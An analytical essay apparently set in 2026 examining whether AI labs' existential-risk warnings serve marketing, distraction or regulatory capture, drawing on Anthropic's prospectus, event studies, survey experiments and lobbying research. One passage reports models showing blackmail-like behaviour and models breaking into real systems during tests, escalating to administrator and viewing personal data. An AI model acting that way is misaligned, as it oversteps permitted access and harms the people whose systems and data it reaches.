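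These explanations are compatible, and it's impossible to tell from the restriction alone which mattered most. The hoax claim depends more on whether the model could do what Anthropic said. If it found serious, previously unknown flaws, the announcement was a true warning that was also good publicity. Otherwise, Anthropic misled its customers as well as the public. Outsiders can check by examining the flaws, so this is one of the few disputes about AI danger that doesn't depend on guessing at anyone's motives.

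Sacks has made a more general charge, that Anthropic times alarming findings to coincide with its product launches. They often do coincide, because companies test a new model before release and publish the results, including any alarming ones, when they release it. A company that wanted publicity would do the same, so the timing does little to show whether publicity is the motive.

Warnings unrelated to testing a particular model would be better evidence, and Amodei's September essay is one. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay. But Anthropic releases models so often, at what its draft prospectus calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence", that a warning on almost any date will be close to a launch. For the timing to support his accusation,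 Sacks would have to show that warnings cluster around launches more than they would by chance.

### The prospectus

Anthropic's stock market listing is the best opportunity so far to see what the company tells potential investors. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator. So when Coxon resigned in September and Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic's leaders already knew the company might soon sell shares. A suspicious observer could see the warnings as promotion for the sale.

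People who follow such sales for a living expected the opposite. On 10 September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the lawyers would handle it.

Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. The prospectus for SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and listed in June, had about 38 pages on risks. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models including its own had shown behaviour resembling blackmail. According to Mills, it also disclosed that four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal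 information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

The extinction warning in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence that the company sincerely believes it. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a danger which later materialises, while listing too many dangers does little harm. Lawyers would have wanted the extinction warning included even if nobody at Anthropic believed it, because the company's own staff had been making the same warning on the record.

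The blogger thezvi read the filing closely and reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the problem of getting AI to do what people intend as mostly routine. He concluded that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He takes the danger very seriously himself, so he may be quick to call it downplayed. But if Anthropic's leaders thought that fear attracted investors, the S-1 was the place to use it, and they seem to have toned it down.

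The founders' letter to shareholders is closer to what the accusers have in mind. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," they wrote, and "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, which quotes the letter, notes that Anthropic presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. Here danger is a selling point, because it implies that the technology is powerful and gives investors a reason to fund a careful company. But the danger described is much vaguer than a specific threat such as a model stealing passwords.

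Much of the rest of the risk section is a list of ways in which danger could cost the company money.

Public warnings make it harder for an AI company to defend itself against lawsuits, because it can't plausibly tell a court that it didn't know about a danger it has described for years. Anthropic expects that people may sue it over what its models do. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a warning that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

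Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any frontier lab, not just its own, could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". The company listed this as a threat, although some rules might hurt its rivals more. Its own warnings add to the threat because they prepare the public to see an accident as the first of many.

A reputation for caution can lose a company business as well as win it. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company would not agree to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned that the dispute might lead other customers to delay buying or to demand extra protection in their contracts. The dispute began with that refusal, though, rather than with any prediction of extinction.

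Investors may not like caution either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to weigh shareholders' interests against a stated benefit to society. Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said that this might make some investors discount the shares. Anthropic told investors that safety work is expensive and that its returns are unclear. Earlier in September, it had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Wang and Soni note that it did not disclose the amount in money. If Anthropic had expected safety to pay for itself, it would have had good reason to publish a bigger number.

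None of this settles whether companies gain more than they lose by warning about AI. It does suggest that a profit-seeking company would rather warn about distant, general dangers from AI as a whole than about its own models breaking into other people's computers last spring, though Anthropic has done both.

### What share prices can show

The obvious way to find out whether companies profit from warnings is to look at share prices afterwards. Economists use event studies to try to separate the effect of one piece of news on a share price from everything else that moves it.

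The researcher first fixes the moment when the news reached traders. She then looks at the months before it to work out how the share normally moves with the market, and uses this to calculate what the share would have done on the day without the news. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here *b* is how much the share usually moves for every 1% the market moves, and *a* is how much it usually moves when the market is flat. Suppose *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.5 for a chipmaker. If the market falls 2% after a warning, the chipmaker's shares would be expected to fall 3%. If they fall 4%, the abnormal return is −1%. She then compares that 1% with how far the shares stray from their expected return on ordinary days. If they often stray by 2%, the 1% is not evidence that the warning had an effect.

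The method can work well for AI. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues compared companies whose workers do many tasks that generative AI could take over with companies whose workers do few. After the release of ChatGPT, shares in the more exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more. But they studied how investors reacted to a product, while the accusation of salesmanship is about reactions to a warning. When a warning comes out together with a product, their effects can't be separated.

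The warnings of September 2026 are a poor test of whether such warnings raise AI share prices. Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, when US markets were closed. They reopened on Monday the 14th, the same day Trump called the whole thing a hoax and phoned Huang on stage. Traders that day were reacting at once to a call for a slowdown, to Altman's and Musk's support for it, and to a president who made clear he would not impose one. Coxon's resignation had also been in the news for days, so share prices already reflected some of the alarm. A rise in AI shares that Monday could mean that investors saw the warnings as good for AI companies, or that they were relieved there would be no new rules.

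There was also no share price that would clearly show whether a warning had helped the lab that gave it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which makes most of its money elsewhere, and xAI's owner also launches rockets. That leaves suppliers such as Nvidia, whose profits depend on how many chips all the labs buy together. If a warning persuades customers to leave OpenAI for Anthropic, as the theory that warnings are a sales tactic predicts, Nvidia may sell as many chips as before and its share price may not move. If investors fear a slowdown, Nvidia's shares may fall even though the warning has won the lab customers. Some suppliers, including Nvidia, have since bought shares in Anthropic, which makes their own share prices even harder to interpret.

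For Anthropic, there are at least rough valuations from prospective buyers. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October they thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. This was after the September warnings and after Reuters had described the draft prospectus and its discussion of existential risk, so neither had deterred them. Later that month Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and the estimate dropped to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4%, and the estimate dropped again, to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion. The reported reasons were the company's accounts and the market. The full list of risks also came out during those weeks, but any effect it had can't be separated from the effects of the accounts and the market.

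The first day of trading is no more informative. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the sale price. But the listing was a rare chance to buy shares in a leading AI company, and one analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) thought that some buyers didn't want to miss it. Another firm estimated that index funds, which have to buy regardless of what anyone says about extinction risk, would take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

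The seven founders' combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and WGCU reports that they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. They had a motive to say whatever would raise the share price, but nobody has shown which statements raised it.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, an event study of its next warning will be possible, after several months of ordinary trading to establish how the shares normally behave. Even then, it could measure only part of what investors think, because a share price can't reflect the chance of extinction in the usual way. As thezvi remarks, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and its bonds will "perform identically". An investor who believes in a 10% risk of extinction has no reason to pay less for the shares because of it, since no other investment would do better if extinction happened. So a high price doesn't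 show that investors think the warnings are false or that the warnings attracted them.

### The distraction argument

Deflection also depends on several steps. Journalists and politicians must take up the possibility of a future catastrophe and, because their time and money are limited, neglect the harm AI does now. The companies responsible for that harm must then face fewer laws and less bad publicity as a result.

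A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion. The philosopher David Thorstad added that politicians gain too, because they can talk about the future instead of their own failure to deal with present problems. Some critics care as much about money and people as about attention. Bristow and colleagues describe a complaint that researchers worried about extinction have "hijacked" the conversation and are better at recruiting students and placing allies in influential positions. The other side disputes this imbalance.

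Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed an argument from such complaints. Its two premises are that talk of existential risk has four effects, and that anything with these effects distracts people from present harm. For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone if it occurred. They reached the following answers.

| Supposed effect | Does it occur? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
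|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes; funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown; money could go to both problems |
| Executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Partly; they are prominent, but so are academics and others | Unlikely; executives are powerful in every industry | It could, but this is normal business behaviour |
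| Companies steer debate towards the future | Little evidence | Doubtful | Somewhat, if they also play down present harm |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not, as of 2024 | California's veto suggests otherwise | In principle |

Two of their arguments are stronger than a table can show. One is that executives whose products do harm, as in the tobacco and energy industries, have usually denied it. Exaggerating a danger would also be an odd way for AI executives to escape regulation, because frightened voters tend to want more of it. The other argument is that a company that wanted everyone to discuss catastrophe would be unlikely to silence its own staff, yet OpenAI employees complained in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop them from telling regulators about safety risks.

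Other parts are weaker. Swoboda and colleagues claim that talk of existential risk can increase attention to other risks, but they call their own evidence for this only suggestive. Having "no evidence" that the talk raised investment also doesn't show that it didn't. And they excuse Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit for concentrating on existential risk by comparing it to a climate summit that leaves out habitat loss. A critic could reply that this concedes the point, because there was one summit and it concentrated on extinction. Uuk's position at the Future of Life Institute is a reason to check such passages carefully, but not to dismiss the parts that hold up.

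Some of the newer evidence comes from the critics. Luccioni and LaCroix report that opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 elections, that polls show most Americans against building more of them, and that New York and San Francisco had temporarily halted construction. This came within weeks of the loudest public warnings of extinction yet, so if those warnings were meant as a distraction, they did not draw attention away from data centres.

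Data centres may be a special case, however, because the people who live near them vote. Someone whom a biased program turns down for a job may never find out about the bias, and is much easier to overlook.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, published in PNAS in 2025, is the best direct test of deflection. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments in the United States and Britain with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a convenient analysis afterwards.

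Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described harm it was already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation, or emphasised its benefits. They then measured how concerned the participants were about different dangers. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups afterwards is the effect of the headlines. If the distraction argument were right, people who had just read about catastrophe should have cared less about present harm.

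The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harm. Participants in general worried much more about what AI was already doing than about existential risk. This also counts against the critics, because there was plenty of concern about present harm that the headlines could have reduced.

The sample was large enough that Hoes and Gilardi probably didn't miss a big effect. They could have missed a very small one, and a small effect on each reader might add up over years of coverage. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also much less exposure than living through a month like September 2026. The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading, so they can't show what the same people would remember a week later or ask of their representatives.

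### Hearings and front pages

The critics' best reply is that deflection was always mainly about the attention of institutions, which could be scarce even if the public's is not. A survey respondent can call ten dangers serious without choosing between them. But a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, a newspaper has one front page, and a civil servant who is writing rules for frontier models has less time to write rules for hiring software.

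This reply is sound as far as it goes, and Hoes and Gilardi's results don't weaken it. But it makes the distraction argument a claim about legislatures and newsrooms, which can be tested against their records. One could count hearings, bills and articles on bias, copyright, labour and surveillance before and after a burst of warnings, and compare the changes with those for a subject unrelated to AI. The bills on deepfakes that California's governor signed in 2024 are a small piece of such evidence, and they don't support the critics. But they come from one state in one year, and nobody knows what else the legislators would have passed if they hadn't spent months on a bill about catastrophe.

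Even a full count would miss one version of the complaint. Luccioni and LaCroix object to how people described the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In their view it was a failure of corporate security at OpenAI, which the law already has ways of dealing with. Talk of "rogue" autonomous agents, they argue, made it sound like the unpredictable behaviour of a machine. On this account, the warning changes whom people blame for the harm without drawing attention away from it.

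That would be a real benefit to a company, and it could happen even if surveys showed no drop in concern. It would be easy enough to test by describing the same incident to two groups, to one as an escape by an AI and to the other as a lapse by its owner, and asking both who should pay for the damage. Anthropic doesn't appear to be relying on people to blame the machine, since its list of risks includes being sued for what its models do.

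## Would safety rules protect the leading companies from competitors?

A company could also profit from fear of AI if that fear led legislators to pass rules that its competitors found harder to obey. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of attempting this. Economists have studied the tactic for half a century, in industries such as airlines, trucking and tobacco, and understand fairly well when it works. It could work in AI too, but the main American laws so far spare most small firms, and the leading companies have usually lobbied for weaker rules.

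### How a company can profit from being regulated

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the Chicago economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He argued that an industry with political power would ask for rules instead of cash because new firms would arrive to share the cash, whereas a rule can keep them out. He proposed that every industry with enough power will try to control who may enter it.

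One of his examples is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Another is the weight limits that Texas and Louisiana set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while those that served only one could carry 14,000.

Stigler also thought that politics limits what the largest firms can get. Small firms have more influence over legislators than over the market, so they tend to receive more than their share. When the US government set oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. An AI law that exempts small developers would fit this part of his theory well, though people who cite him against AI laws rarely mention this part.

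*George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket praises the article but says he overclaimed, above all in writing that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, has defended a milder version of Stigler's theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. The banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many small banks to close. So a safety rule can do some good and still favour big companies.

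In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how such rules find support. When he reviewed proposed regulations for the government, he expected businesses to fight the expensive ones, but some were afraid he would get rid of those rules. He compared this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when the bars are shut. The regulators are content too, because the law is easy to administer.

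The Baptists in this story believe what they say, and Sunday drinking may be as harmful as they think. Anyone who applies the phrase to AI therefore accepts that some of the people who want rules are sincere, which contradicts the claim that the concern is a hoax.

Andreessen used the theory against people who want AI rules, but it also fits the opponents of rules, who have a similar coalition. Academics who want to study open models, which anyone can download, object to restrictions on principle, and investors in AI start-ups object to the same restrictions because they cost money.

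The mechanism comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983). A firm can gain from a costly rule if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own costs, as long as the firm doesn't lose too many customers. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the leading firm's cost of serving each customer and $4 to every other firm's. The other firms raise their prices, and the market price goes up by $3. The leader then earns $2 more on each customer it keeps.

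Raising competitors' costs is often a better strategy than selling at a loss until they go bankrupt. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) showed that the threat is more credible and that the strategy can work even if no competitor leaves the market.

However, *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, notes that this argument is about costs that rise with each extra unit sold. An annual safety report costs an AI company the same however many customers it has, so it gives the leader's competitors no direct reason to raise their prices. A fixed cost protects the leader mainly by driving other firms out or stopping new ones from starting. Anyone who says that safety paperwork protects the frontier labs should be able to name firms that it has stopped, or at least describe the sort of firm it would stop.

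Companies have used fixed costs in this way. In 2009 Congress passed a tobacco law that imposed expensive testing, reporting and advertising rules on every cigarette maker. Philip Morris, the largest, was the law's loudest supporter in the industry, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Researchers who describe this case in ProMarket also found that, across the US economy, larger firms are significantly more likely than smaller ones to lobby for tougher rules with fixed costs. So it is reasonable to be suspicious when a leading AI company asks for regulation.

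### What it takes to prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that scholars have been far too quick to treat suspicion of regulatory capture as proof. Their favourite example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a lawyer who would soon be attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railways. Olney wrote that the commission set up by the law could be "of great use to the railroads" because it satisfied the public while supervising very little. Scholars quoted the letter for decades as evidence that the railways had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one interested observer predicted this.

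They count something as capture only if the industry brought it about deliberately, and if it happens consistently or repeatedly. To prove it, an accuser needs three things:

- an account of what the public interest is, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action by the industry that was intended to cause the shift and plausibly caused a good part of it

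An industry benefiting from a rule is not enough to prove regulatory capture. The industry may benefit by accident, or because a rule that serves the public also suits it. Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent will let some real cases go undetected, but they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. It is weak if the industry has made the rules worse but they still do more good than harm. People who allege capture often demand that the rules be abolished, which makes sense only if the capture is strong. Carpenter and Moss suspect that most of it is weak.

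### Who pays when small firms are exempt

Suppose an AI law costs every developer $5 million a year in lawyers, testing and paperwork. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but 10% for one that takes in $50 million, which could easily turn the smaller company's profit into a loss. People who allege regulatory capture have this situation in mind.

If the law exempts companies with revenue under $500 million, the small company pays nothing and the giant still pays its 0.01%, so the law slightly favours the small company. A company with revenue of $501 million has the most reason to complain, because it pays about 1% of its revenue, a hundred times the giant's share, while a rival with $499 million pays nothing. The extra $2 million in sales may therefore cost it $5 million. A company near the threshold might well put off growing, or sell itself to one of the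 giants.

The $5 million figure is hypothetical, and complying with a law that mainly requires companies to publish documents may cost much less. But the example shows that a law can help or hurt small firms, depending on which companies it covers.

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations in total. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of its duties apply only to those developers whose revenue in the previous year was above $500 million.

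Developers below that threshold are not completely exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that everyone who trains a very large model has to publish a transparency report, with details such as the model's release date, intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Amodei's defence of the law, that it spares all but the largest developers, therefore needs a small correction, because a start-up that trains such a model still has some paperwork.

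This paperwork seems unlikely to stop anyone. If a training run cost $1 billion, even our invented $5 million would add only 0.5%. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of AI lobbying, quotes a think-tank economist who said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

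The revenue test also counts the revenue of a company's affiliates, meaning any company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same owner. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the law, shows that indirect control counts too. A large company therefore can't gain an exemption by training its models in a small subsidiary, and a start-up loses its exemption if it sells itself to a large company.

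| Law | Computing power used in training | Test based on money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, extra duties for the most powerful models | Over 10^25 operations | None |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million |
| California SB 53, transparency reports | Over 10^26 | None |
| California SB 53, most other duties | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | Over 10^26 | Over $100 million spent on computing power |
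| New York RAISE Act, as later amended | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million |

New York's original RAISE Act covered developers based on how much they spent, so it would have applied to a lab with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell. The amended version uses revenue instead, which exempts the same lab from most of the act's duties. This change is good for new competitors but less good for safety, because a developer's lack of customers doesn't make its model less dangerous.

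The EU's law is the most likely of these to burden a small firm. Its computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and it does not exempt companies with low revenue from the extra duties (DLA Piper, 2025). A European start-up could reach the threshold long before it made any money.

For developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the cost of a legal duty matters less than whether they can carry it out at all. They can publish a safety report as easily as any other developer. But they can't comply with a law that makes them monitor how people use a model, or withdraw it after an accident, because copies are already on other people's computers. Exempting small firms doesn't help Meta, which has published many open-weight models and earns far more than $500 million. A law could therefore hurt open-weight developers badly without hurting small firms, or the reverse.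 SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so it does little harm to either group.

The leading companies also have advantages that don't depend on the law. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found that the most advanced part of the market tends towards monopoly, because training a model is very expensive and each extra use of it is cheap. Talent, data and computing power are also scarce. Brookings, which published the paper, takes money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but the conclusion is hardly favourable to them. So if only three or four companies are training frontier models a few years after a safety law passes, that won't show that the law kept the others out.

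Vipra and Korinek warn that leading companies may lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Establishing whether the companies have done so would require examining their letters and meetings.

### What the companies asked for

The best evidence for the accusation is Sam Altman's request to a US Senate committee in May 2023 for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models. A licence is the control over entry that Stigler described. Altman also said that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source developers, but a licensing agency might eventually have done so anyway. Congress passed no such law, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous".

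OpenAI was asking for less regulation in Europe even while Altman was asking for more in Washington. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had told EU officials the year before that GPT-3, then one of its main models, was not in itself a high-risk system. The draft AI Act would have imposed much stricter duties on high-risk systems. Wei and colleagues cite this report as an example of a wider pattern, in which companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private.

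Other companies also tried to narrow the EU's law. People who followed the negotiations told Wei and colleagues that companies had asked for a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold, so that the law would cover fewer models. Some wanted to move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them. One of the lobbyists was Cédric O, a former French minister who had co-founded the start-up Mistral and wanted a provision that would exempt it. He was trying to change the law in his company's favour, but Mistral was a small company trying to escape a rule rather than a large one trying to impose it.

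SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was a good test of what the leading companies wanted. It would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and made developers liable if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. Few start-ups could afford to train such a model. If the leading companies had wanted a law that burdened newcomers, we might expect them to have supported this one, or at least to have tried to lower the $100 million threshold.

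OpenAI, Google and Meta all wrote letters opposing SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. In its August 2024 letter, OpenAI said that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, campaigned against it on behalf of "Little Tech", the firm's term for startups.

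Anthropic took a middle position on SB 1047. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. Among other changes, it wanted the state to lose the power to punish a developer before any harm had happened, and it opposed a new state agency for frontier models. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then gave the bill a lukewarm endorsement, writing to the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Sacks's portrayal of Anthropic as driving the states to regulate doesn't fit very well with the company's efforts that summer to weaken the bill.

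Legislators similarly narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", according to an official analysis for the California State Assembly. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. But one change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, the figure in an earlier Assembly analysis, to more than 50 in the final law.

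Before the governor signed SB 53, OpenAI wrote to him proposing that California treat a company as complying with the state's rules if it had joined the EU's voluntary code of practice or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Large labs were much more likely than small ones to have such arrangements already. If anything in the dispute would have given the leading companies an advantage, it was this proposal, which came from a company that never endorsed the bill.

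Anthropic may have a selfish reason to support SB 53 that has nothing to do with start-ups. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic had published its own safety framework in 2023, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. But the competitors who would have to catch up are other large developers, such as xAI and Meta. This version of the accusation may be partly true, but Sacks made a different one, and the public may need a law that makes every large lab match the careful ones.

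Companies' requests about federal law are harder to classify. In comments to the White House science office in March 2025, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all asked the federal government to override state AI laws. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed that ban in *The New York Times* and asked for a national transparency law instead. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

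A single national rule could help small companies, which can't afford lawyers in every state, and this is the reason the companies gave for wanting one. It could also remove strict state laws without putting much in their place, which critics assume is the aim. Both reasons may be true, and judging how much each matters would require comparing a detailed federal bill with the state laws.

Most of these requests were for less regulation. Companies can also use weak rules to escape their duties to the public, but that is a different complaint from Sacks's, and its remedy is stricter law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though it adds that they have often exploited existing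 rules. The concession is useful because the opposite claim would help the case against a central regulator.

### What researchers have found about the lobbying

Wei and colleagues have done the most detailed study of how AI companies try to influence policy. In January and February 2024, they conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staffers, academics and people at think tanks in the United States, the EU and Britain. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewers asked what regulatory capture would look like, who was lobbying for what, and which methods of influence mattered most.

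| Channel of influence | Interviews in which it came up as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Setting the agenda means influencing which questions officials discuss. Talk of catastrophe could do this, and critics of the frontier labs say that it does. But the interviewees mostly described companies telling officials instead that regulation would lose America the "AI arms race" with China, that safety conflicts with innovation, and that open-source software drives economic growth. They also said companies liked to move the discussion to technical details, where officials can't easily argue with them. One interviewee complained that companies disparage outside experts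 and say that people who build AI know there is nothing to fear, which is the opposite of using fear to win rules.

Most interviewees worried that companies would face weak rules or none. Only three discussed whether companies were using regulation to gain an advantage over competitors, and two of them, including the economist who mentioned billion-dollar training runs, doubted it. Most interviewees did not think that US AI policy had been captured at all.

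The researchers interviewed only seventeen people, some of whom they found through personal contacts. They also showed the interviewees a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. Interviewees could report only what they had seen or heard, and a company that wanted to hurt its competitors would not say so openly. But the interviewees dealt with the lobbying directly, and if companies had been pressing hard for barriers to entry in 2023, more than three of them would probably have mentioned it.

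Wei and colleagues also noticed that some companies and investors who accuse others of capture seem to benefit from making the accusation. Their examples include Andreessen and LeCun. This is a reason to hold accusers to the standard they apply to Anthropic, though it doesn't make their accusations false.

The newer studies use written records instead of interviews. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025, including the negotiations over the EU AI Act and the summit in Britain that critics accused of focusing on extinction. They found 249 cases that fit one of 27 patterns of corporate influence. Two of the most common were the claim that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, and companies' evasion of existing laws on privacy, copyright, labour and competition.

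Notably, these researchers, several of whom are strong critics of the industry, emphasise companies resisting rules rather than frightening governments into passing them. Their count is limited because it measures what journalists reported, and their definition of "capture" doesn't require proof that a company changed a law.

US federal agencies invite written comments before they make rules, and some scholars fear that companies swamp the agencies with technical material that nobody else can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did.

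So businesses were not overwhelming the agencies with research, and the researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture AI rules through comments alone. However, a count of citations can't show what a company asked for or whether it got it. A comment with two footnotes may also be more effective than one with fifty if its author has personal access to the regulator. Tran and colleagues note that companies have much larger advantages in other areas, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress. In 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington.

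### Does any case qualify?

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, no AI law or decision discussed here is a proven case of capture. The cases fail for different reasons.

The licences Altman requested could have protected OpenAI from competitors, and he might have intended them to. But Congress did nothing, so the request was at most attempted regulatory capture. Even that is doubtful because Altman later changed his mind, and a company that badly wanted a barrier against competitors would presumably have kept asking for one.

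There is plenty of evidence that companies lobbied over the EU AI Act, some of it in their own words, but it is much less clear how far they succeeded. Some companies tried to remove the duties for general-purpose models, but the final law kept them. The French and German governments also wanted lighter rules, partly to help their own start-ups, so it is hard to say how much of any change was due to the companies.

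The veto of SB 1047 gave OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz what they wanted, but some academics and several Democratic members of Congress had also asked the governor to reject the bill. He said a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. An accuser would have to show both that the bill would have served the public interest and that the governor's stated reason either was not his real one or came from the companies. People who share the same concerns about AI still disagree about whether the bill would have served the public interest.

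The narrowing of SB 53 comes closest. Independent audits plausibly serve the public interest, because companies would otherwise assess themselves. Legislators removed the audits, and according to the state's own analysis, the changes were a response to opposition. But there is no proof of intent, and opponents may have sincerely believed that the audits were impractical. According to the earlier analysis, legislators had already delayed the audits until 2030 because the AI auditing industry hardly existed yet.

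If this was capture, it weakened the rule and was what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because Californians still get safety frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblower protections that they would not have without SB 53. That would be a reason to restore the audits, not to repeal the law.

To support his accusation, Sacks would need evidence that Anthropic wanted SB 53 to hold back smaller companies, and that the law did hold them back. An internal email might show the motive, but evidence of the effect will be hard to find because the law requires so little of small companies.

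## Who would gain and who would lose if AI development slowed?

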